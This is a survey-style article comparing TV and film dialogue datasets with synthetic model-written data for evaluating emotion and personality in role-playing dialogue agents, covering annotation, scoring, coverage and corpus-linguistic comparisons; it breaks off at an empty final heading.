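# Recorded television and film dialogue versus synthetic role-play data for evaluating dialogue agents

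## The two kinds of test material and what a score is meant to show

A role-playing agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, instructed or trained to speak as a given character. The character may come from a television series or from history, or a developer may have invented it. *ArcANE* (2026) reports that such agents appear in interactive fiction, games, companion apps and personal assistants, and *EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds mental health support.

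Developers test dialogue agents on two kinds of material. Recorded dialogue comes from television or film. Writers script it, actors perform it, and annotators later label the characters' emotions and personalities. A language model writes synthetic dialogue, even when the character comes from a real show. How well a score on either kind predicts an agent's behaviour with a real person depends a good deal on the test's design.

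Emotion and personality have their own tests because an agent can get every fact about a character right and still sound generic. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) argues that recalling what a character knows is different from behaving as that character would. Feng and colleagues make a similar case for emotion, arguing that people's feelings shift during a conversation, that these shifts differ between characters, and that an agent with flat or misplaced emotions is unconvincing in the role.

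Most of this work measures personality with the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity about ideas and experience), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety, low mood and volatile feelings). Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, traces the scheme from Carl Jung's contrast of introverts and extraverts, through Hans Eysenck's questionnaires, to the five-trait version of Norman and Goldberg. One current questionnaire has 60 short items, twelve for each trait, with half describing the trait's high end and half its low end. People normally fill it in about themselves, but annotators fill it in for fictional characters.

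Sutcliffe also distinguishes explicit specifications of a personality, such as trait scores or a few descriptive sentences, from implicit ones, which consist only of a character's lines in a show. Much of the difference between recorded and synthetic tests arises because recorded tests tend to use implicit specifications, while synthetic tests tend to use explicit ones.

### From a television scene to a test item

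To collect recorded dialogue, people first watch television series and select conversations from them. *CPED* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese dataset, draws on 40 series about daily life, chosen from 100 for their frequent emotional interaction and distinctive characters. Workers marked where each promising conversation started and ended, and a second worker confirmed the choice. Software then read the subtitles off the screen, and annotators separated the lines where it had run two speakers' words together.

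Three psychology experts then labelled every line for emotion and for what the speaker was doing (asking, apologising, refusing and so on). They used the video and audio as well as the text, and the team kept the majority label. If the experts still could not settle on a label after a second attempt, the team discarded the sample. This is reasonable, but it removes lines that careful viewers interpret differently, and those may be the more emotionally interesting ones. *M3ED* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by allowing several emotions on one line and keeping any that at least two of three annotators chose. In CPED, the experts filled in the Big Five questionnaire for each character only after finishing a series.

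The developer turns a labelled scene into a test by hiding the character's last line. In Feng and colleagues' formal description, the agent receives a triple (R, C, E), where R is the character, C is the dialogue so far and E is the set of emotion labels on that dialogue. It returns a pair (u, e), where u is a new line and e is its emotion. The reference labels, which the benchmark treats as correct, are the scripted line u* and the human label e*.

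There are several ways to compare the two pairs. The strictest gives credit only if e and e* are the same emotion. A lenient version gives credit if both are positive, both neutral or both negative. Feng and colleagues also use an intermediate score, which gives partial credit for emotions that lie close together on scales of pleasantness, arousal and dominance. They also compute how similar u and u* are in meaning. Over many lines, they can build an emotion transition matrix for the agent and another for the original character. Each matrix is a table of the probabilities that the speaker moves from one emotion to another. They then measure the gap between the two tables.

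Small choices in this procedure change what the test measures. In CPED's reply-writing task, some models are given the correct emotion and only have to express it, whereas Feng and colleagues make the agent choose an emotion and let it name its choice. In *MERRY*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead have a panel of other language models infer the emotion from the agent's reply, which brings machine judgement into a test built on television footage. For speech, Chen, Xue and Guo (2026), in *ActorMind*, give the agent the words of a line from the sitcom *Friends* and treat the actor's original delivery as a proxy for the correct one. They acknowledge that people interpret emotional expression very differently, but use a single performance because a test needs a repeatable standard.

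### From a profile to a test item

Synthetic role-play data starts with a written description of a character, which typically covers temperament, background and relationships, and sometimes includes a few sample lines. *SpeechRole* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data because clean recordings of real characters are scarce and copyright restricts their use. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it because a game developer may learn little from a fixed-cast benchmark about the character they want to deploy.

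A language model then supplies the situation. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), PersonaGym uses a model to pick settings that suit the persona from a pool of 150 and write questions for them. Jiang and colleagues have a model write both the user's and the character's lines. Wu and colleagues simulate a group scene in which one model selects the next speaker. When the character under test is due to speak, two models each propose a line, and a judge decides which quality that turn should test and keeps the better line.

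The agent under test now replies, and a language model, called the model judge, scores the reply. In *PHASE-Tree* (2026) the judge gives one mark from 1 to 5 for consistency with the profile and another for fit with the conversation. It is told to ignore anything it may know about the character from elsewhere, so a trait that the profile omits doesn't affect the mark. Jiang and colleagues distrust marks given in isolation because they can vary with the wording of the judge's instructions. Their judge rates each reply alongside synthetic reference replies, and the score is the ratio of the two ratings. A score of 1 therefore means that the reply was rated as highly as the synthetic references, not that it matches what the character would have said.

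### One reply, marked twice

In a hypothetical television drama, Lena runs a bakery with her younger brother Marco. On the night before a wedding, Marco admits he has sold the delivery van. In the broadcast scene, Lena answers, "Lovely. You can carry the cake." Two of three annotators hear anger and the third hears disgust, so the label is anger.

The tester hides Lena's answer and gives the agent everything before it. The agent replies, "You sold it? How do we get to the wedding?" and labels its emotion as fear. That label earns nothing on the strict comparison but full credit on the lenient one, since fear and anger are both negative. The wording has little in common with the script. Nothing is wrong with the reply itself, but it loses marks because a writer chose sarcasm, an actor delivered it sharply, and two out of three viewers called the result anger.

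With synthetic data, the developer writes a character profile instead: Lena, 34, runs a bakery with her brother; she is proud, quick-tempered and hides worry behind sarcasm. A model invents what happened with the van and writes Marco's confession, and the agent gives exactly the same reply as before. There is no hidden line this time, so the judge compares the reply with the profile and gives it 3 out of 5 because Lena shows her worry openly rather than being sarcastic. The same reply might have earned a 5 if the developer had left sarcasm out of the profile.

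In a test built from recorded dialogue, the reference label reflects decisions that particular people made about one moment in a story. In a synthetic test, the reference is the profile as the judge interprets it. A good answer can score poorly on a recorded test because it differs from the script, while an answer that anyone who had watched the show would find wrong can score well on a synthetic test.

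### What "real" means in this literature

Researchers often describe the recorded material as real. Wang and colleagues call their television clips "real-world" videos, and Feng and colleagues write of "real dialogue data" when the source is *Friends*. The word is a fair way to distinguish these lines from machine-written text, because people wrote and performed them, but it is misleading if it suggests that the recordings capture natural conversation. Zhao and colleagues are more careful and say that television clips can "simulate" spontaneous emotional behaviour. The word "spontaneous" can mislead in the same way. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) use it in the subtitle of *EmotionDialogCN*, a dataset performed by 119 professional actors.

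Dialogue can be spontaneous, scripted or model-written. Spontaneous conversation is unscripted talk between people, recorded as it happens. Scripted dialogue is written and performed by people, but its writers know how the scene ends and want to keep an audience watching. Model-written dialogue has no human writers or performers. Role-play research usually compares scripted with model-written dialogue and mostly leaves out spontaneous conversation, partly for practical reasons. *Affective-NLI* (2024), a paper on recognising personality in conversation, uses television scripts because recording people's daily conversations raises privacy concerns.

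The CPED paper, which uses television dialogue in place of natural conversation, describes the two as much alike in their linguistic features. But it warns that television covers a limited set of situations and topics, that screenwriters use slang and swearing for comic effect, and that the mix of emotions may differ from ordinary life as a result.

Many benchmarks combine human-written and model-generated material. RoleBench, as *Thinking in Character* (2025) describes it, takes its character profiles from film and television scripts and then generates role-play samples from those profiles. SpeechRole also has familiar characters speak lines that a model wrote. MERRY does the reverse, taking its lines from television while a model summarises web pages into profiles, which volunteers correct. CoSER, a benchmark based on novels, has one model play every character in turn to re-create a scene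 from the book. In *LLMs vs. Chinese Anime Enthusiasts* (2025), a model writes the questions, and both human fans and models answer them in character. Calling any of these simply "real" or "synthetic" hides who supplied the character, the other speaker's lines, the reference reply and the labels.

### Validity, coverage and annotation depth

Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so a test can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. If an agent's emotions match Lena's across 200 hidden lines, that is decent evidence that the agent reproduces Lena's emotional habits, but very weak evidence that it would calm a frightened customer.

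Coverage is the range of characters, situations, emotions, languages and users that a benchmark samples. Selection rules can quickly narrow it. For M3ED, Zhao and colleagues told workers to choose from genres such as family drama and romance, and to take only two-person scenes with a clear topic, visible facial expressions and intelligible voices. These rules make labelling easier, but they exclude a family row where four people shout at once, or a conversation where somebody mumbles and looks away. A synthetic benchmark can include such scenes with little extra effort, though its range then depends on the kinds of scene that the generating model tends to write.

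Annotation depth is how many kinds of label a dialogue carries, whether they apply to a line, a dialogue or a speaker, and what evidence supports them. A shallow annotation might record only that a character is low in agreeableness. *Revealing Personality Traits* (2024) adds deeper annotation to CPED's dialogues. Its annotators rate each trait as high, low or uncertain, describe the behaviour that supports the rating, and identify the dialogues in which it occurs. Readers can then check the rating against those dialogues and may disagree with it, because a detailed label can still be wrong.

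### Three claims that a score may support

The most modest claim is that the agent resembles a particular fictional character. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this character fidelity and separates it from abilities that don't depend on the character being played. Recorded tests suit this claim well, within the limits of one script. Synthetic tests often support a narrower claim. *PHASE-Tree* states that its profile score does not measure authenticity to any real or fictional persona, so if an agent's profile includes only half of Lena's character, a perfect score shows only that the agent resembles that half.

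A second claim, easily conflated with the first, is that the agent resembles people in general. *PersonaArena* (2026) groups human-likeness with the stability of a character's personality, and Wang and colleagues interpret their comparison of emotion transitions as partly a measure of human-likeness, although the standard is a set of television characters. Supporting this claim directly would require comparing the agent with spontaneous conversation from a wide range of speakers, or asking people to judge it against such conversation.

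The third claim, that the agent behaves well with actual users, matters most for companionship and emotional support, and it is the furthest from what either kind of material contains. Tan, Xiong and colleagues, in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, complain that evaluations of emotional support often rely on short, static dialogues. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) notes that the best-known role-play benchmarks mainly measure how well a model matches a target identity, and treats usefulness on a task separately. Some scoring schemes combine fidelity and usefulness. The judge in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, gives a single score for both fidelity to the persona and responsiveness to the user's message and feelings.

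Imitating a character well can conflict with responding well to the user. Suppose a user of a companion app really has lost a van, and a week's income with it, and tells the agent playing Lena. The reply "Lovely. You can carry the cake" would be an excellent imitation of Lena, but it would be unkind to the user.

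## What the datasets contain: characters, situations and labels

### English: one sitcom, many datasets

Most of the recorded English material comes from *Friends*, an American sitcom about six friends in New York, and the datasets built on it reuse much of one another's material. EmotionLines, from 2018, contains 1,000 dialogues from the show's transcripts. Five crowd workers labelled each line with one of six emotions (joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or disgust), "neutral" or "non-neutral". In the dataset, 2,772 lines are labelled "non-neutral" because the workers agreed that the speaker felt an emotion but not on which one.

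Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2018) added video and sound to EmotionLines in *MELD*. When they matched the transcripts to the subtitles, they found that some EmotionLines dialogues combined lines from separate conversations, including one that begins in season 6 and ends in season 5. They dropped these and asked three graduate students to label the remaining lines again while watching the clips. "This guy fell asleep!" had been labelled only as non-neutral from the text, but the new annotators, who could see the speaker's face and hear his voice, labelled it as anger. About 42% of MELD's lines have fewer than five words, so the text alone often gives an annotator little evidence of the speaker's emotion.

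FriendsPersona rates speakers' Big Five personality traits in 711 dialogues. Each dialogue is rated separately, so the same character can be rated agreeable in one and disagreeable in another. Chen and colleagues, who built CPED, object that this contradicts the idea that personality is coherent. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2021) averages the ratings to give each of the six main characters a single profile. Its dataset, PELD, combines these profiles with emotion labels from MELD and from EmoryNLP, another *Friends* dataset. Each of PELD's 6,510 items is a three-line exchange in which the target character speaks, somebody answers, and the target character speaks again.

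Some of the averages don't fit the characters. Joey, an easy-going actor, scores 0.61 for conscientiousness, while Monica, whose compulsive tidiness is a running joke in the show, scores 0.46. Joey also has the lowest extraversion of the six. A system given these scores as a description of Joey would start with a character few fans would recognise.

ActorMindBench uses speech from the same cast. Chen and colleagues ran the sound of season 1 through software that removed music and background noise, separated the speakers and transcribed their speech. This produced 7,653 lines in 313 scenes, a little over five hours of speech. The language model Llama 3 then wrote a description of each scene and condensed the characters' Wikipedia pages into profiles. The lines have no human emotion labels.

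### Chinese: more shows and more kinds of label

The two large Chinese datasets both draw on many series, but CPED has far more dialogues per speaker. M3ED has 990 two-person dialogues from 56 series and 626 speakers, or about three dialogues per speaker. CPED has 11,835 dialogues from 40 series and 392 speakers, or at least thirty dialogues per speaker on average. M3ED is therefore more useful for checking whether a system can recognize emotion in many different people, while CPED has enough material on its main characters to show their habits.

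CPED also has the richer labels. Its 13 emotion labels include gratitude, relaxation, worry and two catch-all categories for other positive and negative emotions. Each line has one of 19 dialogue acts, such as comforting, commanding or speaking ironically, and annotators recorded where the scene takes place. Characters have an age group, a gender and a high, low or unknown rating on each Big Five trait. Those who rarely speak go into a single group called "other", with no personality rating.

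PersonalityEvd, the dataset from *Revealing Personality Traits*, covers 72 of CPED's speakers. The team started with 30 dialogues per speaker and kept 1,924 in total. They removed dialogues that revealed nothing about the five traits and dialogues in which a character showed contradictory traits. They accept that people behave inconsistently but found such cases too hard to label. As a result, the characters are probably slightly more consistent in the dataset than on screen.

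### Model-written and mixed datasets

*RoleLLM* (2023) introduced RoleBench, which has 100 characters and 168,093 samples. A GPT model wrote the answers in character. Some questions are general instructions from other datasets, and others test what the character knows. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), which uses RoleBench for evaluation, describes scoring an agent by how much its wording overlaps with the reference answers. Since a model wrote those answers, an agent can score well by phrasing things as that model would.

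In *MMRole*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write roughly 14,000 dialogues in which 85 characters discuss images. The characters comment on an image alone or talk about it with a user or another character from the same series. They include fictional and historical figures, as well as invented ordinary people, so no model could have learned about the latter elsewhere. GPT-4 wrote better dialogue when told it was an assistant playing the character than when told it was the character.

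Two datasets add synthetic speech. OmniCharacter, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison in their work on MERRY, covers 20 characters and has a fixed list of emotions. SpeechRole, by Jiang and colleagues, is much larger, with 98 characters and about 112,000 dialogues written by GPT-4.1. They cloned each character's voice from short clips of the original performance but gave every user the same synthetic voice.

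CharacterBench has 3,956 characters in 25 subcategories, far more characters than RoleBench, and 22,859 samples with human annotations. *CHARACTERBENCH* criticizes other benchmarks for often involving only one category of character. Its dataset has fewer than six samples per character, against nearly 1,700 in RoleBench, so it can show whether a model copes with many roles, but it provides little evidence of how the model sustains any one of them. According to *Thinking in Character*, some of CharacterBench's tests use model-generated queries and replies, while others use manual annotation and interactions in real user scenarios.

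*CharacterCraft* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese dataset intended to bring literary dialogue closer to the way people address a chatbot. In *AnthroDial* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two agents exchange private messages, and each decides when to write, whether to follow up after a silence and when to stop. The conversations cover everyday chat, online games and longer relationships between characters with detailed backstories. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), published two months earlier, uses the name AnthroDial for a similar framework, so a score reported under that name is ambiguous without the paper's title.

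| Dataset | Dialogue | Language | Characters | Size | Labels and descriptions | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionLines | *Friends* transcripts | English | *Friends* cast | 1,000 dialogues; 14,503 lines | Emotion of each line | S.-Y. Chen and colleagues |
| MELD | *Friends* video | English | 407 | 1,433 dialogues; 13,708 lines | 7 emotions and 3 sentiments, by line | Poria and colleagues, Singapore University of Technology and Design and others |
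| FriendsPersona | *Friends* | English | *Friends* cast | 711 dialogues; 8,157 lines | Big Five, by speaker in each dialogue | H. Jiang, X. Zhang and J. Choi |
| PELD | *Friends* scripts | English | 6 main | 6,510 exchanges; 10,468 distinct lines | 7 emotions; averaged Big Five | Wen and colleagues, Hong Kong Polytechnic University |
| ActorMindBench | *Friends*, season 1 audio | English | 6 main | 313 scenes; 7,653 lines | Speaker; model-written scenes and profiles | Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
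| M3ED | 56 television series | Chinese | 626 | 990 dialogues; 24,449 lines | 7 emotions, including blends; age, gender | Zhao and colleagues, Renmin University and others |
| CPED | 40 television series | Chinese | 392 | 11,835 dialogues; 132,762 lines | 13 emotions, 19 dialogue acts, scene; Big Five, age, gender | Chen and colleagues, South China University of Technology and others |
| PersonalityEvd | CPED | Chinese, with English translation | 72 | 1,924 dialogues; 32,673 lines | Big Five by dialogue and by speaker, with evidence | *Revealing Personality Traits*, Renmin University |
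| MERRY-Data | CPED | Chinese | 257 | 3,978 dialogues; 25,507 samples | CPED emotions; model-written face, body, voice and profile | Wang and colleagues, South China University of Technology and others |
| RoleBench | Model-written, from script-based profiles | 95 English and 5 Chinese roles | 100 | 168,093 samples | Profile; reference answers | *RoleLLM*, Beihang University and others |
| MMRole | Written by GPT-4 about images | English, Chinese | 85 | 14,346 dialogues | Profile; reference replies | Dai and colleagues, Renmin University |
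| OmniCharacter | Model-written, with synthetic speech | English | 20 | About 10,000 dialogues | Profile; voice | H. Zhang and colleagues |
| SpeechRole | Written by GPT-4.1, with cloned voices | English, Chinese | 98 | 111,846 dialogues | Profile; reference voice | Jiang and colleagues, Fudan University and others |
| CharacterBench | Mixed | English, Chinese | 3,956 | 22,859 samples | Human annotations on 11 main qualities | Zhou and colleagues, Tsinghua University and others |
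| CharacterCraft | Literary, adapted | Chinese | – | – | Replies in character | Yin and colleagues, Wuhan University |
| AnthroDial | Two agents messaging | Chinese | – | Three subsets | Profile; situation; model judge's scores | Liu and colleagues, several universities and game companies |

### From a single line to a whole character

Suppose Lena, the baker from the earlier example, snaps at Marco about the van. An annotator would label that line as anger. Over the whole conversation she may seem anxious and volatile, although across the series she is usually the calm one. Psychologists call the temporary pattern a state and the lasting one a trait. Most datasets label individual lines, characters or both, but not whole conversations.

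PersonalityEvd includes evidence for its personality labels. GPT-4 first drafted a high, low or uncertain rating for every trait in every dialogue, citing the lines that supported it. Twelve psychology undergraduates corrected the drafts, redoing about 30% of them, and two graduate students checked the results. Six more undergraduates then rated the speakers' lasting traits. Three were assigned to each speaker, and they read the dialogues, filled in a personality questionnaire and agreed on a written justification for each part of a trait. For neuroticism, they justified anxiety, depression and emotional volatility separately. The team then converted the questionnaire scores to "high" or "low" by splitting them at the median.

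A large share of the dialogue ratings are "uncertain", because one conversation rarely reveals all five traits. The dialogues average 17 lines, about half of them spoken by the character under study. A benchmark that rates a single reply on all five traits therefore relies on evidence that trained annotators often couldn't find in a whole conversation.

Most of the detail in synthetic datasets is in the character profiles. An MMRole profile includes an introduction, a personality, a life story, the main relationships and some catchphrases, which is more than CPED records about any character. But the dialogues usually have no emotion labels. A developer could easily add some by telling the generator which emotion to write, but those labels would record the instruction rather than what the model wrote. If the model wrote a flat line when asked for anger, the line would still be labelled "anger"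 until someone checked it.

Voice, face and body need another kind of annotation. MELD and M3ED come from video, but their labels cover only emotion, not details such as a speaker looking down or her voice rising at the end. An agent that has to produce gestures or a tone of voice needs descriptions of such details to learn from and to be scored against.

### How MERRY-Data adds model-written descriptions to television

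Wang and colleagues built MERRY-Data to fill this gap. They kept CPED's two-person dialogues and its emotion labels, and used models to write nearly everything else, including the profiles and a summary of what had happened before each scene. A model called Doubao wrote the summaries from episode outlines, and twenty student volunteers checked them.

Software isolated the speech and measured its speed, pitch and volume over time. DeepSeek-V3 used these measurements to describe the vocal delivery, without processing the sound. GPT-4o-mini described the face and body from video frames, using a picture of the character to tell who was who. Doubao then looked for faulty descriptions and suggested corrections, and the volunteers reviewed the descriptions it had flagged. The team repeated this once.

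Each sample averages 34 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of spoken words and 513 tokens of model-written descriptions of face, body and voice. Although the benchmark uses recorded video, it contains about fifteen times as much model-written text as scripted dialogue, before counting the profile.

Doubao flagged a description if it didn't match either the video or the emotion label. Checking against the label helps to catch mistakes, but it may also remove accurate descriptions of characters who hide their feelings. If Lena is furious but smiles pleasantly at a customer, the checker could flag an accurate description of her face because it doesn't match the label "anger", and suggest something angrier. An agent trained on such corrections may learn to show every emotion on its face.

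Three graduate students later compared 100 samples with the video and gave the descriptions average marks between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. These samples came only from descriptions that the models had already passed as correct, so the marks are weak evidence about the ones that needed repair. MERRY-Data is the most detailed of the recorded datasets. Its lines and emotion labels come from people, but its descriptions of how the characters looked and sounded may be less trustworthy.

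### What television leaves out

Neutral is the most common emotion label in the recorded datasets, applied to 47% of lines in MELD, 41% in M3ED and 32% in CPED. Fear is the label on only 358 of MELD's 13,708 lines and 395 of M3ED's 24,449.

This affects the scores as well as the training. M3ED's main measure is a weighted F1. For each emotion x, the F1 score balances the cases a system misses against its false alarms. The overall score then weights each emotion by n, the number of test lines that carry it:

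weighted F1 = Σ(nₓ × F1ₓ) / Σnₓ

M3ED's test set has 4,201 lines, and 65 of them are fearful. If each emotion is weighted by its share of the lines, a system that never detects fear loses only about 1.5 points out of 100. Wang and colleagues use this weighting in MERRY's main measure of emotional consistency. The weighted score fairly summarizes performance on this mix of lines, but it is a poor guide for a companion app, where missing one frightened user may matter more than misreading twenty neutral remarks.

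The imbalance is hard to repair. Wen and colleagues tried to create more examples for PELD by swapping in synonyms and by translating lines into another language and back, but the lines were so short that most results were either odd or identical to the originals. They also grouped the emotions into positive, neutral and negative, which evens out the numbers but loses information. MELD's annotators had marked each surprised line as pleasant or unpleasant, but PELD counts all surprise as positive, even a character's shock at bad news.

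The labels also affect how rare an emotion appears. Fear accounts for 7% of the lines in PELD's exchanges but under 3% in MELD, although both datasets come from *Friends*. PELD adds labels from EmoryNLP, which uses a different list of emotions, and keeps only exchanges that involve the main cast. Wen and colleagues say their mix of emotions reflects everyday conversation, but they do not compare the two.

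The range of characters is narrow too. Five of the nine recorded datasets in the table come from *Friends*, and three of the other four come from CPED's 40 series. MELD, PELD and ActorMindBench all concern the same six characters, so results on them are not three separate confirmations, and those characters probably appear in the tested model's training data. M3ED has a wider cast, but only 34 of its 626 speakers are children and 74 are elderly. In CPED, more characters rate high than low on every trait except neuroticism, on which more rate low. Careless, withdrawn or disagreeable characters are therefore less common, although a role-playing agent may well have to play one.

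### What a generator can add, and what it repeats

The best argument for synthetic data is that a developer who needs 500 frightened teenage characters can generate them with a language model. Some teams use this freedom carefully. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes taking 12 distinctive characters from a novel and inventing 13 more to balance personality, gender, age and style. Each character has one version for male users and one for female users. A television series has no such versions because its characters speak to each other rather than to a user.

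Synthetic characters are also easy to produce in large numbers. *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expands short descriptions from a large collection called Persona Hub into full character profiles. For MMRole's invented people, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce the whole list in one request and instructed it to reflect the diversity and complexity of human society. Producing the list together lets the model avoid repetition, but the list still reflects how a single model represents a diverse society.

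Without intervention, generators tend to produce repetitive dialogues. For SpeechRole, GPT-4.1 wrote roughly 800 single-turn and 800 multi-turn dialogues for each of the 98 characters, about 157,000 in total. Jiang and colleagues compared the dialogues by meaning and kept only one from each set of near-duplicates. The finished dataset has about 112,000 dialogues, so some 45,000 were removed, presumably most of them at this step. Because the filter catches only near-duplicates, it would not remove a thousand differently worded conversations in which a user asks politely and a character gives a complete, well-organised answer.

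Liu and colleagues address repetition earlier in the process. Their system stores characters and situations as separate cards and combines two characters with one situation. It alternates between finding suitable characters for neglected situations and finding new situations for existing characters, giving priority to rarely used cards. This should spread the conversations more evenly over the available cards, but it can't add kinds of characters or situations that the model never generated.

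Synthetic datasets also reuse one another's characters. Of SpeechRole's 98 characters, 80 come from the RoleBench project and 18 from the ChatHaruhi collection. Chandler and Joey from *Friends* reappear in the image-and-text dataset that *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026) describes.

Every dataset in the table is in English, Chinese or both, and only five of RoleBench's 100 roles are Chinese. A generator could write role-play in other languages, such as Swahili or Portuguese, but the results would be hard to check, which partly explains the lack of such datasets. Wang and colleagues say they worked mainly in Chinese because they lacked qualified people for quality control and human assessment in other languages. Even with generated dialogue, someone still has to judge whether a character sounds right.

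### Copyright, privacy, cost and the missing user

Recorded dialogue has owners, which limits what researchers can release. Poria and colleagues released their clips after receiving legal advice that distributing very short ones counts as fair use. Zhao and colleagues were more cautious with M3ED, releasing only the names of the series, their annotations and numerical features extracted from the faces and voices. Chen and colleagues released CPED's text with similar features. These restrictions make the labels harder to check, because a reader who doubts an anger label has to find the episode first. It probably helped the MERRY project that three of its four authors had also worked on CPED.

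Synthetic data reduces the need for material from existing films, series and games but does not remove it. SpeechRole's voices come from clips of real performances. Some clips are from a game whose terms allow non-commercial research, and others are from films and series, which the team used but did not redistribute. *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* used the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write extra sample lines for characters that had too few, followed by manual review. The characters' images still came from films, series, games and the web.

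The privacy concern about recording daily life extends to social media. Wen and colleagues chose *Friends* over online conversations because labelling the personalities of online speakers would take too long and might invade their privacy. Labelling fictional characters doesn't require anyone's consent.

Expert time is likely to limit annotation more than money. Zhao and colleagues paid students 100 yuan per series to select dialogues, 200 yuan for full annotation and 100 yuan for emotion labels alone. If one annotator did the full job and two others labelled only emotions, the 56 series would have cost 28,000 yuan (about $4,400), including selection. Labelling personality is more demanding, since PersonalityEvd needed 18 psychology undergraduates and two graduate students for 72 characters, even with GPT-4 writing the first drafts.

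Both recorded and synthetic datasets represent the user poorly. Yin and colleagues report that the queries in existing role-play datasets differ from the language real users write. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) add in *RMTBench* that most benchmarks reduce the conversation to isolated questions and answers. Their benchmark has 80 characters and more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue in two languages, and it organises conversations around what the user wants instead of the character's background. Asking a character when she opened her bakery tests the agent's knowledge of her biography, but a user at the end of a bad day is more likely to write "ugh, today", and the agent has to work out how to respond.

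*The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), a survey of role-playing research, reports from practical experience that character datasets alone are not enough to train a product that satisfies its users. It recommends adding data from role-play forums, where people write both sides of the conversation, and logs from commercial services such as Character.AI. The logs contain what real users say to an artificial character, which neither a screenwriter nor a generator can reliably supply. They also contain users' private conversations, which raises a privacy problem that television scripts do not.

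## Corpus comparisons of spontaneous, scripted and model-written talk

Linguists test how closely television dialogue resembles ordinary talk by comparing how often features such as pronouns, contractions, "um" and "you know" occur in transcripts of each. Researchers now do the same with model-written dialogue. The results matter for benchmarks built from either scripted or model-written dialogue, because a benchmark can only test how an agent handles the kinds of talk it contains.

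### *Friends* beside American conversation

In *Television dialogue and natural conversation*, Quaglio compared transcripts of the sitcom *Friends* with the American conversations in the Longman Grammar Corpus to find out whether teachers of English as a second language could use the show as a model of real speech. The book-length version, *Television Dialogue* (2009), covers nearly 100 linguistic features.

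Quaglio relied on a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. Biber noticed that features of language tend to travel together. A text with many contractions usually has many present-tense verbs and many uses of "you" as well, and relatively few nouns and long words. A statistical procedure called factor analysis finds such groups, and each group becomes a "dimension". To place a text on a dimension, the analyst converts the rate of each feature into a standard score z, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average text, and then adds and subtracts:

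dimension score = Σ z(features that rise together) − Σ z(features that fall as the others rise)

Biber's first dimension runs from dense, informational prose to "involved" language such as a chat between friends. Others concern storytelling and persuasion.

On these dimensions, *Friends* was much like face-to-face conversation, and Quaglio considered it a fairly accurate representation for teaching purposes. But the show and the conversations differed in their use of vague language ("sort of", "or something") and emotional language. The book has a chapter on each, as well as chapters on informal and narrative language.

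Both findings can be true because a dimension score is the sum of the scores for individual features. Suppose a script scores +3 on emphatic words such as "really" and 0 on hedges such as "sort of", while a recorded chat scores 0 on emphatics and +3 on hedges. Both features belong to the involved end of Biber's first dimension, so each text gains three points, even though the scripted speaker sounds certain and the recorded one doesn't.

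Other researchers tend to omit the second finding when they cite the work. *Affective-NLI* cites Quaglio's book for the statement that television and natural conversations are "basically the same" in their linguistic features, and on that basis tests a personality-recognition system on FriendsPersona and CPED. It leaves out the difference most relevant to its method, which labels every line with an emotion as a clue to the speaker's personality. If sitcom characters express feelings differently from ordinary people, the clue may work better on the sitcom than in real conversation. CPED also comes from Chinese drama, and a study of one American comedy provides very little evidence about that.

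In *Do Sitcom Conversations Fully Depict Those in Natural Settings* (2024), Li and Xiao compared *Friends* with the Santa Barbara Corpus of Spoken American English on word length, keywords, discourse markers, personal pronouns, religious words and vocatives (names or titles used to address people). The sitcom's characters used more intensifiers and vocatives, and fewer tentative modal verbs such as "might". People in the natural conversations explained themselves more and talked more about people who weren't there.

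That last difference matters because an agent has to tell apart the people a user mentions. Someone who tells a companion app about a bad day will probably mention several people who aren't present, such as a boss, a sister and the sister's landlord, whereas a sitcom scene is more often about the people in the room.

Li and Xiao also found fewer expletives in *Friends* than in natural talk, although the CPED paper warns about comic swearing. Both could be right about their own material, since writers for American network comedies of the period had little freedom to use expletives.

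### Soap operas, genres and films

A comparison with one sitcom may not hold for other television. *TV shows, authenticity, and language learning* compared a soap opera and a sitcom with natural conversation, grouping linguistic features by three characteristics of conversational situations. The soap opera was closer to natural conversation than the sitcom on two of the three, real-time interaction and the expression of feelings and attitudes. The second matters more for a benchmark of emotion.

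*Lexical diversity as a predictor of genre in TV shows* reports that a model using only measures of lexical diversity assigned 714 episodes to four genres with about 91% accuracy. Because vocabulary differs this much between genres, M3ED's family dramas and romances may resemble ordinary talk either more or less closely than *Friends* does. Quaglio's results don't show which, and the genre studies cited here cover English.

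Fehr, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations*, looked at film. Their natural material was 1,655 video calls between strangers, recorded in 2020 and containing 9.2 million words. They compared these with film scripts, first scene by scene and then with all the conversations in a film joined together. One measure was how fast new words appear. Under Heaps' law, the vocabulary N after t words grows roughly as

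N(t) ∝ t^β

The exponent β was nearly the same for the video calls (0.65), single film conversations (0.64) and whole films (0.63). But as with Biber's dimensions, the overall values were similar while the underlying linguistic features differed. Interjections made up 11% of the words in the calls and only 3% in the films.

The 11% figure is open to some doubt. Fehr and colleagues' software counted 1.5 million interjections when they removed the punctuation and 598,000 when they kept it, as they did in the main analysis. They also worked from scripts, and actors may add hesitations that aren't written there.

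### "Mm-hm" in eight languages

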